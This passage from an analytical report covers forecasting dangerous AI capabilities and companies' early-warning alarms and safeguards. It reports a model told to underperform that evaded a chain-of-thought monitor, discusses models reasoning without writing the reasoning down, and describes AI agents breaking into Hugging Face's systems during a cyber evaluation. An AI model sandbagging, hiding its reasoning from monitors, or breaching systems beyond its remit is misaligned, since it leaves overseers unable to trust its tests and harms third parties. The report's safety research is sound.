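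*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study that Pachocki helped supervise, found that models with a lower pretraining loss are better at reasoning without writing the reasoning down. This ability makes a model harder to monitor, and Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives better pretraining as one reason for OpenAI's declining ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. A company could use the relationship between loss and unspoken reasoning to estimate, as soon as pretraining ends, how much harder the finished model will be to monitor, and start work on other methods before further training makes the model useful. But draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, notes that changes to a model's architecture can increase unspoken reasoning further, so the company would have to measure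 the relationship again after each such change.

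## How forecasts have fared with and without a scale

Developers can forecast capabilities by extending a trend in success counts, capability scales or pretraining loss, on the assumption that the trend will continue. Enough of these forecasts have reached their target dates to check how well this works. Some forecasts of dangerous capabilities made without a scale, from expert judgment or the computing power used in training, can now be checked too.

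### Five questions for a warning system

The table lists what a developer would want to know. It compares pass-fail verdicts from a single test aimed at the capability threshold with a latent scale that testers infer from many tasks.

| Question | Can verdicts on one test answer it? | Can a latent scale answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model crossed the threshold? | Yes | Only if someone has marked the danger level on the scale |
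| Is a model close to it? | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| When will a model cross it? | No | Yes, if the pace holds |
| How wide should the margin be? | No | Yes, if the pace holds |
| How do old results compare with those on a replacement test? | Only if testers rerun the old models | Yes, if enough models took both tests |

Pass-fail verdicts work best on the first question, where a scale is weakest. The last question comes up often because testers have to replace tests that models have mastered. A developer who has recorded "not found" on an old test and then on a harder one can't combine the two results into a trend.

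### METR's seven-month trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) describes that trend as smooth. METR also reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 with a horizon of 138 minutes. Someone who trusted the seven-month trend would have expected the best model six months later to reach

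138 × 2^(6/7) ≈ 250 minutes,

or 4.2 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.9.

Part of that error came from the starting point. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose to 214 minutes. From there, the same trend gives 6.5 hours, still too low by a factor of 1.9. The rest of the error could come from faster progress or from an inaccurate measurement of Opus 4.6, whose 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. The corrected forecast lies inside that interval, so this one result isn't enough to conclude that the pace had changed.

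Other models gave better evidence. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months (110 days) in METR's November 2026 update. Doublings were coming almost twice as fast as in the 2025 paper. More and longer tasks would have improved the measurement of GPT-5, but a forecaster in 2025 still couldn't have used them to predict what companies would do in 2026.

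People who expected a change of pace didn't always do better. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that very fast progress in 2025 would bring an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 managed a little over two hours, and models passed eight hours about six months after August. In early 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were doubling every three and a half months, but guessed that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. One reader replied that horizons at 80% reliability already seemed to be back on their earlier slope. By November the headline doubling time had barely changed. The slowdown may still arrive in 2027, but a developer who had counted on it in 2026 would have started preparing too late.

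### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because recent progress looked faster than that trend, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

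Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, with ten months of the year left. Cotra's new guess for December was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

The January median implied one doubling roughly every six months. At the pace in METR's November update, the horizon at the end of December would be roughly 65 hours starting from Opus 4.5, or just under 100 starting from Opus 4.6. Both figures are well above Cotra's 80th percentile. On the same assumptions, models would have passed 24 hours between late May and late July, five to seven months before the end of December. The two starting points differ because of measurement error, but the gap between either projection and the forecast 24 hours is mostly due to error about the trend.

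### When models run out of hard tasks

Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR estimated that 19 of the suite's software tasks would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. That left few tasks hard enough to measure the limits of the model's ability.

In the running example, suppose the 20 hardest tasks on the developer's scale are equally hard, and every new model tries each of them once. We can ignore the easier tasks, which add even less information about a strong model. The standard error of the ability estimate, converted into months of progress, then grows as follows.

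| Months since a model first solved half of the hardest tasks | Share solved | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.1 months |
| 3 | 77% | 1.3 months |
| 6 | 92% | 2.0 months |
| 9 | 97% | 3.5 months |
| 12 | 99% | 6.2 months |

Within a year, the standard error is as long as the response time. Testers who want an accurate scale when a model reaches the dangerous level therefore need tasks well beyond that level before any model reaches it.

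According to METR, its larger January 2026 task suite reduced the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By early March, the upper end for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its estimate, while the lower end was only 2.3 times below it. The interval is lopsided because a model that solves nearly every task might be slightly or vastly better than the hardest tasks require. This is a problem for a warning system, which is meant to catch models that are more capable than expected.

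The two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 12.5, or 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a forecast that starts from Opus 4.6 alone has a 13-month range of uncertainty, even if the pace is known perfectly. Using several models narrows this range if their errors differ, but some errors are shared. METR points out that only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task common at a given length have a lot of influence on the estimates.

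Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that several researcher-years went into timing people on two of the suite's components, and that the timings were still incomplete. To keep up with horizons that double every 3.6 months, testers would need new tasks that take people ten times as long each year. Estimating task times takes less work than measuring them, but it introduces other errors. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47%, which would move a forecast date by only one or two months at the current pace. A bias that grows with task length would be worse because it would make the doubling time itself wrong. This would happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, since the recorded times for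 those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Cotra also doubts that the scale keeps its meaning for very long tasks. One person has to fix a bug, but a team can divide up a month-long project. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage others and together carry out projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. But if a developer had set the danger threshold at month-long tasks, or 167 hours, models on the trend line would take almost four months to get there from 80 hours, and they might take much less if they could split the work.

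### The same acceleration, two explanations

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't run out of hard tasks as quickly as a single suite does. Forecasters using it have also had to account for a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an acceleration on four measures: the index, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, a collection of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

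The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, predicted the later part, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. This is a fair test of forecasting because it scores the curves on data that wasn't used to fit them. On three of the four measures, one straight line from 2023 onward did worse than two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upward without a break also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

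To use the best curve in early 2024, a forecaster would have had to know that reasoning models were coming. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies hadn't trained them for that setting. Epoch AI adds that the three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

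In late 2026, a second change of pace raised the question of what was causing it. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took up this guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the pace should keep rising. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had previously given even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now every member thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

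The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reads the record differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. The index's slope doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster, while Anthropic's pace didn't double until late 2025. Anthropic's change could reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later than at OpenAI. On that reading, each company made a one-time gain in pace, and the pace shouldn't keep rising. Both sides accept roughly the same index scores but would plan for very different years. Better benchmarks won't resolve this disagreement soon, and inside information hasn't resolved it either. METR found that much of the confidential evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

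### Benchmarks and real work

A forecast can also predict models' scores on a scale accurately but misjudge how they perform in actual use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, converting the Epoch index to METR's scale gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes and Google's was about nine.

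If the ratio were fixed at 33, real work would lag the scale by five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, and the developer could correct for that. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October, which would lengthen the lag every month. Some of the gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam also discusses.

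METR had warned that its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that models do considerably worse when people grade the work as a whole. Forecasts based on benchmarks would therefore probably be too early for dangers that involve messy work, such as running a research program.

### Asking experts for a date

Without a scale, the usual way to estimate when a capability threshold will be crossed is to ask people. Phuong and colleagues commissioned forecasts of this kind for the dangerous-capability tests they published in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute has since run the largest such survey on AI and biological weapons.

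The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. One question was when a model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the median answer was after 2030. The institute then had virologists take the test and found in 2025 that existing models had already reached that level, so the median was more than five years too late.

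The median expert among the same respondents put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, including the virology result, and fell back to 0.4% if safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders were also in place. A government that accepted both the experts' risk estimates and their dates would have scheduled those protections for the end of the decade, even though, by the experts' own estimates, the risk could already have been several times higher.

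A second survey found that forecasters erred in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the eight-week laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI models.

| Group | With models and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 40% | 30% |
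| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 16% | 8% |
| All respondents (median forecast) | 27% | 12% |
| Actual share completing the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, though they still expected models to double the success rate. The virologists were furthest off, although the groups were small and the differences between them are noisy. Experts did not consistently underestimate AI. In the first survey they expected good test scores too late, but in the second they overestimated fivefold how much models with such scores would help in the laboratory. A capability scale would probably have prevented the first mistake, but it would have done little about the second, which concerned how scores relate to danger.

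After seeing the results, respondents predicted a success rate of 7% for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% for one in 2030. Checking those forecasts would take another year of laboratory work.

### Dates of first passes

A developer with only pass-fail results could still record when models first passed each test in a series and look for a pattern in the dates. In April 2026, AISI reported the first completion of its 32-step network attack. By 1 December, two models had solved its hardest exercise. These dates are at most eight months apart, but a developer can't use them to predict when models will pass the next exercise, because nobody has measured how much harder it will be.

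Dates from more tests help less than one might hope. Suppose models passed four tests at intervals of two, seven and three months, an average of four. If test makers choose difficulties more or less at random, the waiting times roughly follow an exponential distribution, and the 90% range for the next wait runs from less than a week to 21 months. With a scale, the developer would know how much harder the fifth test is than the fourth. In the running example, models take three months longer to master a test if their odds of success on it are 3.3 times lower, whatever the earlier intervals were.

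### Training compute as a substitute

Computing power is the earliest graded measure, since a company knows how much it intends to use before training begins, and it needs no test. For some years it tracked ability well. *METR Time Horizons* cites findings that training compute and time horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year.

Then horizons began to grow about tenfold a year without a matching increase in compute. After two years at that pace, the post's author calculates, horizons would be roughly ten times as long as the old relationship implied. That gap equals about two years of progress at the earlier rate, so someone who predicted ability from compute would have been about two years late.

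A fixed compute cutoff has the same weakness. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, so a 10^26 cutoff would have missed them. Public estimates of the compute behind these models were also typically too high, which was a further problem for outsiders. Kaplan attributes most recent gains to better algorithms. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a cutoff that is right today will be three times too high in twelve months. The developer could lower it every year, but would need some other measure of ability to know by how much.

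### Months against years

The table puts the errors in a common unit. The entry for Cotra assumes METR's November pace.

| Forecast | Basis | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| 12-hour horizon, from GPT-5 and the seven-month trend | Scale | 11 months too late, or 6 with the enlarged suite |
| 24-hour horizon, Cotra's January median | Scale | 5 to 7 months too late |
| 8-hour horizon, the fast scenario Greenblatt considered | Scale | About 6 months too early |
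| Growth in horizons, 2024 and 2025 | Compute | About 2 years too late |
| Score of a top virology team | Judgment | More than 5 years too late |

Forecasts made with a scale missed by less, but the comparison favors them because they looked only a year or so ahead, while the virology question allowed for decades. They also predicted positions on the scale, and nobody in this record used a scale to predict the date of a dangerous capability that has since arrived. Forecasts that reach further along a scale can shift by years, as the AI Futures Project's did in November.

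Comparing forecast waits with actual ones is somewhat fairer. The seven-month trend implied a wait of 17 months from GPT-5 to a 12-hour horizon, and the actual wait was 6 months. Cotra's median implied a wait of almost a year, and the actual wait was probably 4 to 6.5 months. Both forecast waits were roughly two to three times too long. The virology panel expected to wait more than five years for something that had already happened when the institute published its study, so its forecast was much further off on this measure too.

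Errors in the forecasts made with a scale were also visible early, which may matter more for a warning system than their smaller size. Cotra could see within seven weeks that the January forecast was going wrong, while models were still short of 24 hours. There was no evidence against the virology panel's forecast until the institute arranged for virologists to take the test, and by then models had passed the level in question. A company that combines an expert's date with a series of "not found" verdicts is in the same position as the panel.

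Developers can plan around a known record of forecast errors. If forecasts from a scale may overstate the wait threefold, a developer who needs six months for safeguards should start when the forecast wait is 18 months. In the running example, the model's success rate at the dangerous task is then about 1 in 1,300, which is far too low for a pass-fail test to detect, but a scale that includes easier tasks could estimate it. The factor of three is based on only three forecasts, all made during a single acceleration. Two predicted too late a date and one too early. Even if the next forecast's error comes from the same distribution as these three, there is a one in four chance that it will overstate the wait by more than any of them did.

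## How much notice real alarms have given

An alarm about a dangerous capability is much harder to check than a forecast of a benchmark score, which anyone can compare with the actual score once the model has been tested. Nobody knows the day on which a model became dangerous. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have raised at least six such alarms since early 2025, and their reports give dates for most of the steps that followed.

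| Alarm | First sign | Stronger safeguards | Latest finding on the capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | February 2025 | May 2025 | Treated as crossed in June 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology (High) | June 2025 | 2025 | Treated as crossed, as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Before August 2025 | By August 2025 | Not crossed |
| Google DeepMind, biology | August 2025 | August 2025 | Not crossed |
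| OpenAI, cyber (High) | December 2025 | February 2026 | Treated as crossed |
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | August 2026 | August 2026 | Crossed |

### Rising scores below the threshold

Anthropic began preparing for its biological threshold after testing a model that was still below it. The threshold, then called CBRN-3, covered the same kind of help to people with basic technical training as the later CB-1, but also included radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below this threshold to need no new safeguards. But *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model had improved on some proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the work of making a biological weapon. The pace of progress also suggested that a coming model would be near or past the threshold. Anthropic therefore decided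 to give its next leading model the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, whether or not tests showed it needed them.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the notice came from graded results on easier tasks. The verdict of "below the threshold" gave no reason on its own to start work.

Claude Opus 4 followed about three months later, in May 2025, with the safeguards switched on. The main one was a set of classifiers, separate models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), limited how fast data could leave its systems, and required a second person's approval for some kinds of access.

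The response took longer than three months to prepare. Anthropic had already run a bug bounty in 2024 and published its research on the classifiers before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first version of the classifiers still covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. A developer that started from nothing in February would probably not have been ready in May.

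OpenAI has issued two similar public warnings. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and later that year it began treating models as High. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported on 10 December 2025 that OpenAI expected its coming models to reach High in cybersecurity. OpenAI was then privately testing Aardvark, a tool that finds security flaws in software, and setting up an advisory council of experienced defenders. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

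The public therefore had about two months' notice of that release. Notice of the crossing was shorter, because a model exists inside the company before customers can use it. OpenAI both issued the warning and classified the model, so it judged its own prediction. The warning was still useful to outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* anticipated that people might be able to misuse any company's leading model for cyberattacks, so defenders had reason to prepare even if they never dealt with OpenAI. The company later offered $10 million in credits to speed up defensive work, according to its *Trusted access for cyber*.

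### Alerts that stayed on or switched off

The alerts in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* are buffered thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off the alert for cyberattacks, followed by Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's report that a fourth model also set it off. Each time, Google DeepMind found that the model had not crossed the threshold itself.

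The scores behind the four identical results changed a lot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges on a test of key cyber skills. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, less than four months later, solved 11 of 12. The odds of success had risen 22-fold. With so few challenges, the true rise could be as small as twofold, but even a rise of that size was not visible in the four results.

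Google DeepMind had also written a harder set of 13 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. This set leaves room to measure improvement in later models. But scores on the two sets can't be put on one scale, because nobody has published how much harder the new set is.

Deep Think set off the biology alert in August 2025, but Google DeepMind couldn't yet tell whether the model had reached the threshold. The company released it with extra safeguards, including monitoring for misuse and tests of whether people could get around the protections. By November, further analysis had convinced the company that Deep Think was below the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro then didn't set off the alert.

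Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on a set of laboratory questions, and its virology score was not significantly different. The definition of the threshold, however, had changed. In August it covered help with scientific protocols that would substantially increase a poorly equipped attacker's ability to cause mass casualties, while in November it covered help that would add to the expected harm in particular scenarios, for attackers with low to medium resources.

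Google DeepMind thinks the new definition tracks real-world harm more closely, and it may well be right. A model can give accurate answers that an attacker can't use, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested. But the two results come from different rules, so a reader can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert. A developer that changes a threshold can avoid this problem by applying the old and new versions to the same model once.

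### When tests can no longer exclude danger

Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold. The model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them to Opus 4. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the old safeguards because that model's improvements were more modest. Anthropic left open returning Opus 4 to the old safeguards if later analysis allowed it, and warned that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold.

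OpenAI was in the same position in biology more than a year after its first warning. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra exceeded the alarm level on three of four tests for the High threshold. OpenAI treated the model as High "precautionarily" and added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion. Two of the three tests may no longer distinguish between strong models, and the company is considering retiring them.

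The result on one of these two also depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 63% of the questions about tacit laboratory knowledge correctly, below the alarm level of 80%. But it refused many questions, and OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer so that safety training can't hide an ability. That raised the score to 90%. Counting refusals this way is a sensible precaution, but it means a model can set off the alarm by refusing more often.

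The running example shows why an alarm that is raised whenever tests fail to rule out danger can come early. Suppose the developer has the model attempt the dangerous task 20 times and raises the alarm unless the results show, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds less than half the time. Six successes are then enough to raise the alarm. The first alarm comes three months before the crossing in 31% of cases and on the day of the crossing in 67%.

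With only five attempts per model, a single success triggers the alarm, and in 46% of cases the alarm comes at least six months before the threshold is crossed. A test with fewer attempts gives more notice because even a weak model can produce an inconclusive result. With 200 attempts, the alarm would almost always come only when the threshold is crossed. This early notice comes from the testers' uncertainty, so a developer that improves its tests will get less notice unless it also lowers the alarm level.

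Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for the range in which tests can neither confirm nor rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. When it published the third version of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that capability levels set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and the results could no longer show whether the risk was low or high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle the question either.

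This uncertainty hurt Anthropic's plans for persuading others more than it hurt the company's own precautions. Anthropic had hoped to show governments and competitors evidence that a threshold had been crossed and ask them to act as well. "We can't rule it out" was enough reason for Anthropic to switch on its own safeguards, but it was a weak argument for asking a competitor to pay for similar ones.

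Anthropic also said it revised the policy because the political climate had turned against regulation and because a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more dangerous models. It cited a RAND report that describes the strictest level of security for model files as "currently not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds nonbinding public goals. The company thus relies less on test results that trigger fixed duties and more on regular reports explaining its judgment.

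Google DeepMind kept its thresholds and added a third possible result, for when it can't rule out that a model has reached one. It then applies matching safeguards. This is more honest than forcing the evidence into a yes or a no, but an outsider still can't tell whether a model with this label is only slightly likely to be dangerous or almost certain to be.

The zone may also be getting wider, because models are becoming better at hiding what they can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all such questions with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would do this without being told to. But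 OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried, so a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The alarm about Astra came largely from tests of the dangerous capability itself. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The test results were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it released the model along with its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI revised other parts of the system card during September but left the threshold finding unchanged.

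If the finding is right, Astra already had the capability when the alarm came. The lead time was at best zero and probably negative, because Astra must have acquired the capability during training, before the August tests.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the gap between Sol and Astra depends on the test. On an internal test of escaping from restricted software environments, Sol succeeded against 1 of 22 targets and Astra against 10, about a 17-fold increase in the odds of success. The security company Irregular gave both models 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws. Sol solved 34 and Astra 86, a 3.5-fold increase in the odds, which is about the same as one quarter's progress in the running example. To date the crossing from either result, someone would first have had to decide what score marked the start of the danger.

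The evidence that Astra crossed the threshold is strong but incomplete. OpenAI's experts told Astra to attack a browser and gave it no advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. In Irregular's tests, however, Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

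OpenAI was right not to wait for more examples, even though a skeptic could argue that the model had not yet crossed the Critical threshold, since one route to it requires attacks on "many" hardened systems. Tests show only the minimum a model is capable of.

The safeguards came quickly because OpenAI had already started on them. Weeks earlier, its AI agents, which did not include Astra, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks and isolating its research systems more strictly. On 7 August it extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Many research tasks were still on hold on 18 August because they didn't meet the new requirements, OpenAI reported. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, three weeks after the alarm, and on 1 September some smaller experimental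 runs were still waiting.

Work on safeguards against misuse had begun even earlier. OpenAI built the first of them for the model it deployed as High in February, and strengthened them with each launch. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests on one set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three weeks is therefore how long OpenAI needed to extend existing protections, with much of the work on the model stopped, and not how long a company starting from nothing would need.

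The High threshold could have served as an early alarm for the Critical one. About six months passed between the first High model in February and the August announcement, as much notice as the developer in the running example needs. But OpenAI could not have known in February how long the gap would be. Until the summer, it monitored only the training runs and internal uses that it considered riskiest. In biology, the gap between the same two levels has lasted more than a year so far, so the length of one gap is weak evidence for the length of another.

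The August events also led OpenAI to announce that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework behind the alarm, covering training as well as release. The Hugging Face incident supports this change, because the harm came from a model that was still being tested, and a threshold that applies only before deployment would have been too late.

### Whether the early alarms bought time

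Anthropic's biological alarm is the best example of an early alarm that helped. If Opus 4 had the dangerous capability, Anthropic got about three months' notice from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had safeguards ready at launch. If Mythos 5 was the first model to have it, in June 2026, Anthropic got about 16 months' notice, and the ASL-3 safeguards had already been in use for 13 months. Either way, customers never had unprotected access to a model with that capability. Anthropic also found the cost of the safeguards reasonable and used the extra time to improve them.

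However, an alarm that may have come either 3 or 16 months early can't be used to predict when the danger will arrive. Google DeepMind's biological alert switched off under a new definition, and OpenAI may still conclude that its biology safeguards were unnecessary. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that the first biological alarms were early, although it was too small to be conclusive.

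The companies' decisions in biology look right even if all their alarms were early. Their safeguards were fairly cheap, acting too late could have been catastrophic, and people improve classifiers mainly by using them. But the decisions would have looked equally right if the danger had been five years away, so they are not evidence that the alarms showed how close it was.

Cybersecurity is a more demanding case. The safeguards are more disruptive, because they interrupt legitimate work by defenders and restrict the company's own research. Progress was also faster, and the most important alarm came after the capability had appeared. OpenAI handled this by stopping part of its work. A company that was unwilling to stop, or that learned of the capability only after release, would not have had that remedy.

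OpenAI's preparations for the Critical threshold in biology may show whether companies have learned from this. The company is developing four attack scenarios, has held a two-day workshop with 25 specialists, and has published results on four tests, three of them new, with provisional alarm levels. Two of the tests have an alarm level of 0.60. On one, predicting how mutations affect a protein, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 and Astra scored 0.40. On the other, about the packaging of viral shells, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 and Astra scored 0.528.

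Outsiders can use such scores to track progress toward a threshold before anyone declares it crossed. But one score is rising and the other has not moved, so outsiders can't yet use them to estimate when that will happen. OpenAI set the alarm levels for the three new tests partly by surveying 14 experts, and it expects to make changes as it learns more. It is also retiring two earlier tests. On one of them, some versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that each question had a single right answer.

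### Finding a date for the crossing

To measure lead time, researchers need a date for the crossing that doesn't come from the same tests as the alarm. None of the six cases has one, and most also lack an exact date for the alarm. Google DeepMind already had safeguards in place when it published its biological alert, so the alert must have come earlier, but the company didn't say when. The Critical alarm is the only case in which a developer announced its conclusion within a day of reaching it.

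In biology, observed harm is a poor guide to when a capability threshold was crossed, because attacks are so rare. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% if models lack certain abilities and 1.5% if they have them. At those rates, it would take almost 250 years in a row without such an epidemic to shift the odds by a factor of 20 towards models lacking the abilities.

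Cybersecurity provides more countable evidence. In a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that new models abruptly increased the number of flaws people found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They call for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. Researchers could use these reports to check whether attacks on well-protected systems became more common after a particular model appeared. For biology, Bengio and colleagues propose studies of how much models help attackers, paired with practical limits on acceptable risk.

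Researchers could also date a crossing afterwards by testing old models, if developers keep them. An outside group could give Opus 4 and its successors the assessments that led Anthropic to treat Mythos 5 as dangerous, and find the first model that met the same standard. Google DeepMind did something similar when it re-examined Deep Think and concluded that the model had been below the threshold. The testers would have to use only the tools available when each model was new, since today's tools might draw out abilities that nobody could have used at the time. They would also have to apply the same definition of the threshold to every model.
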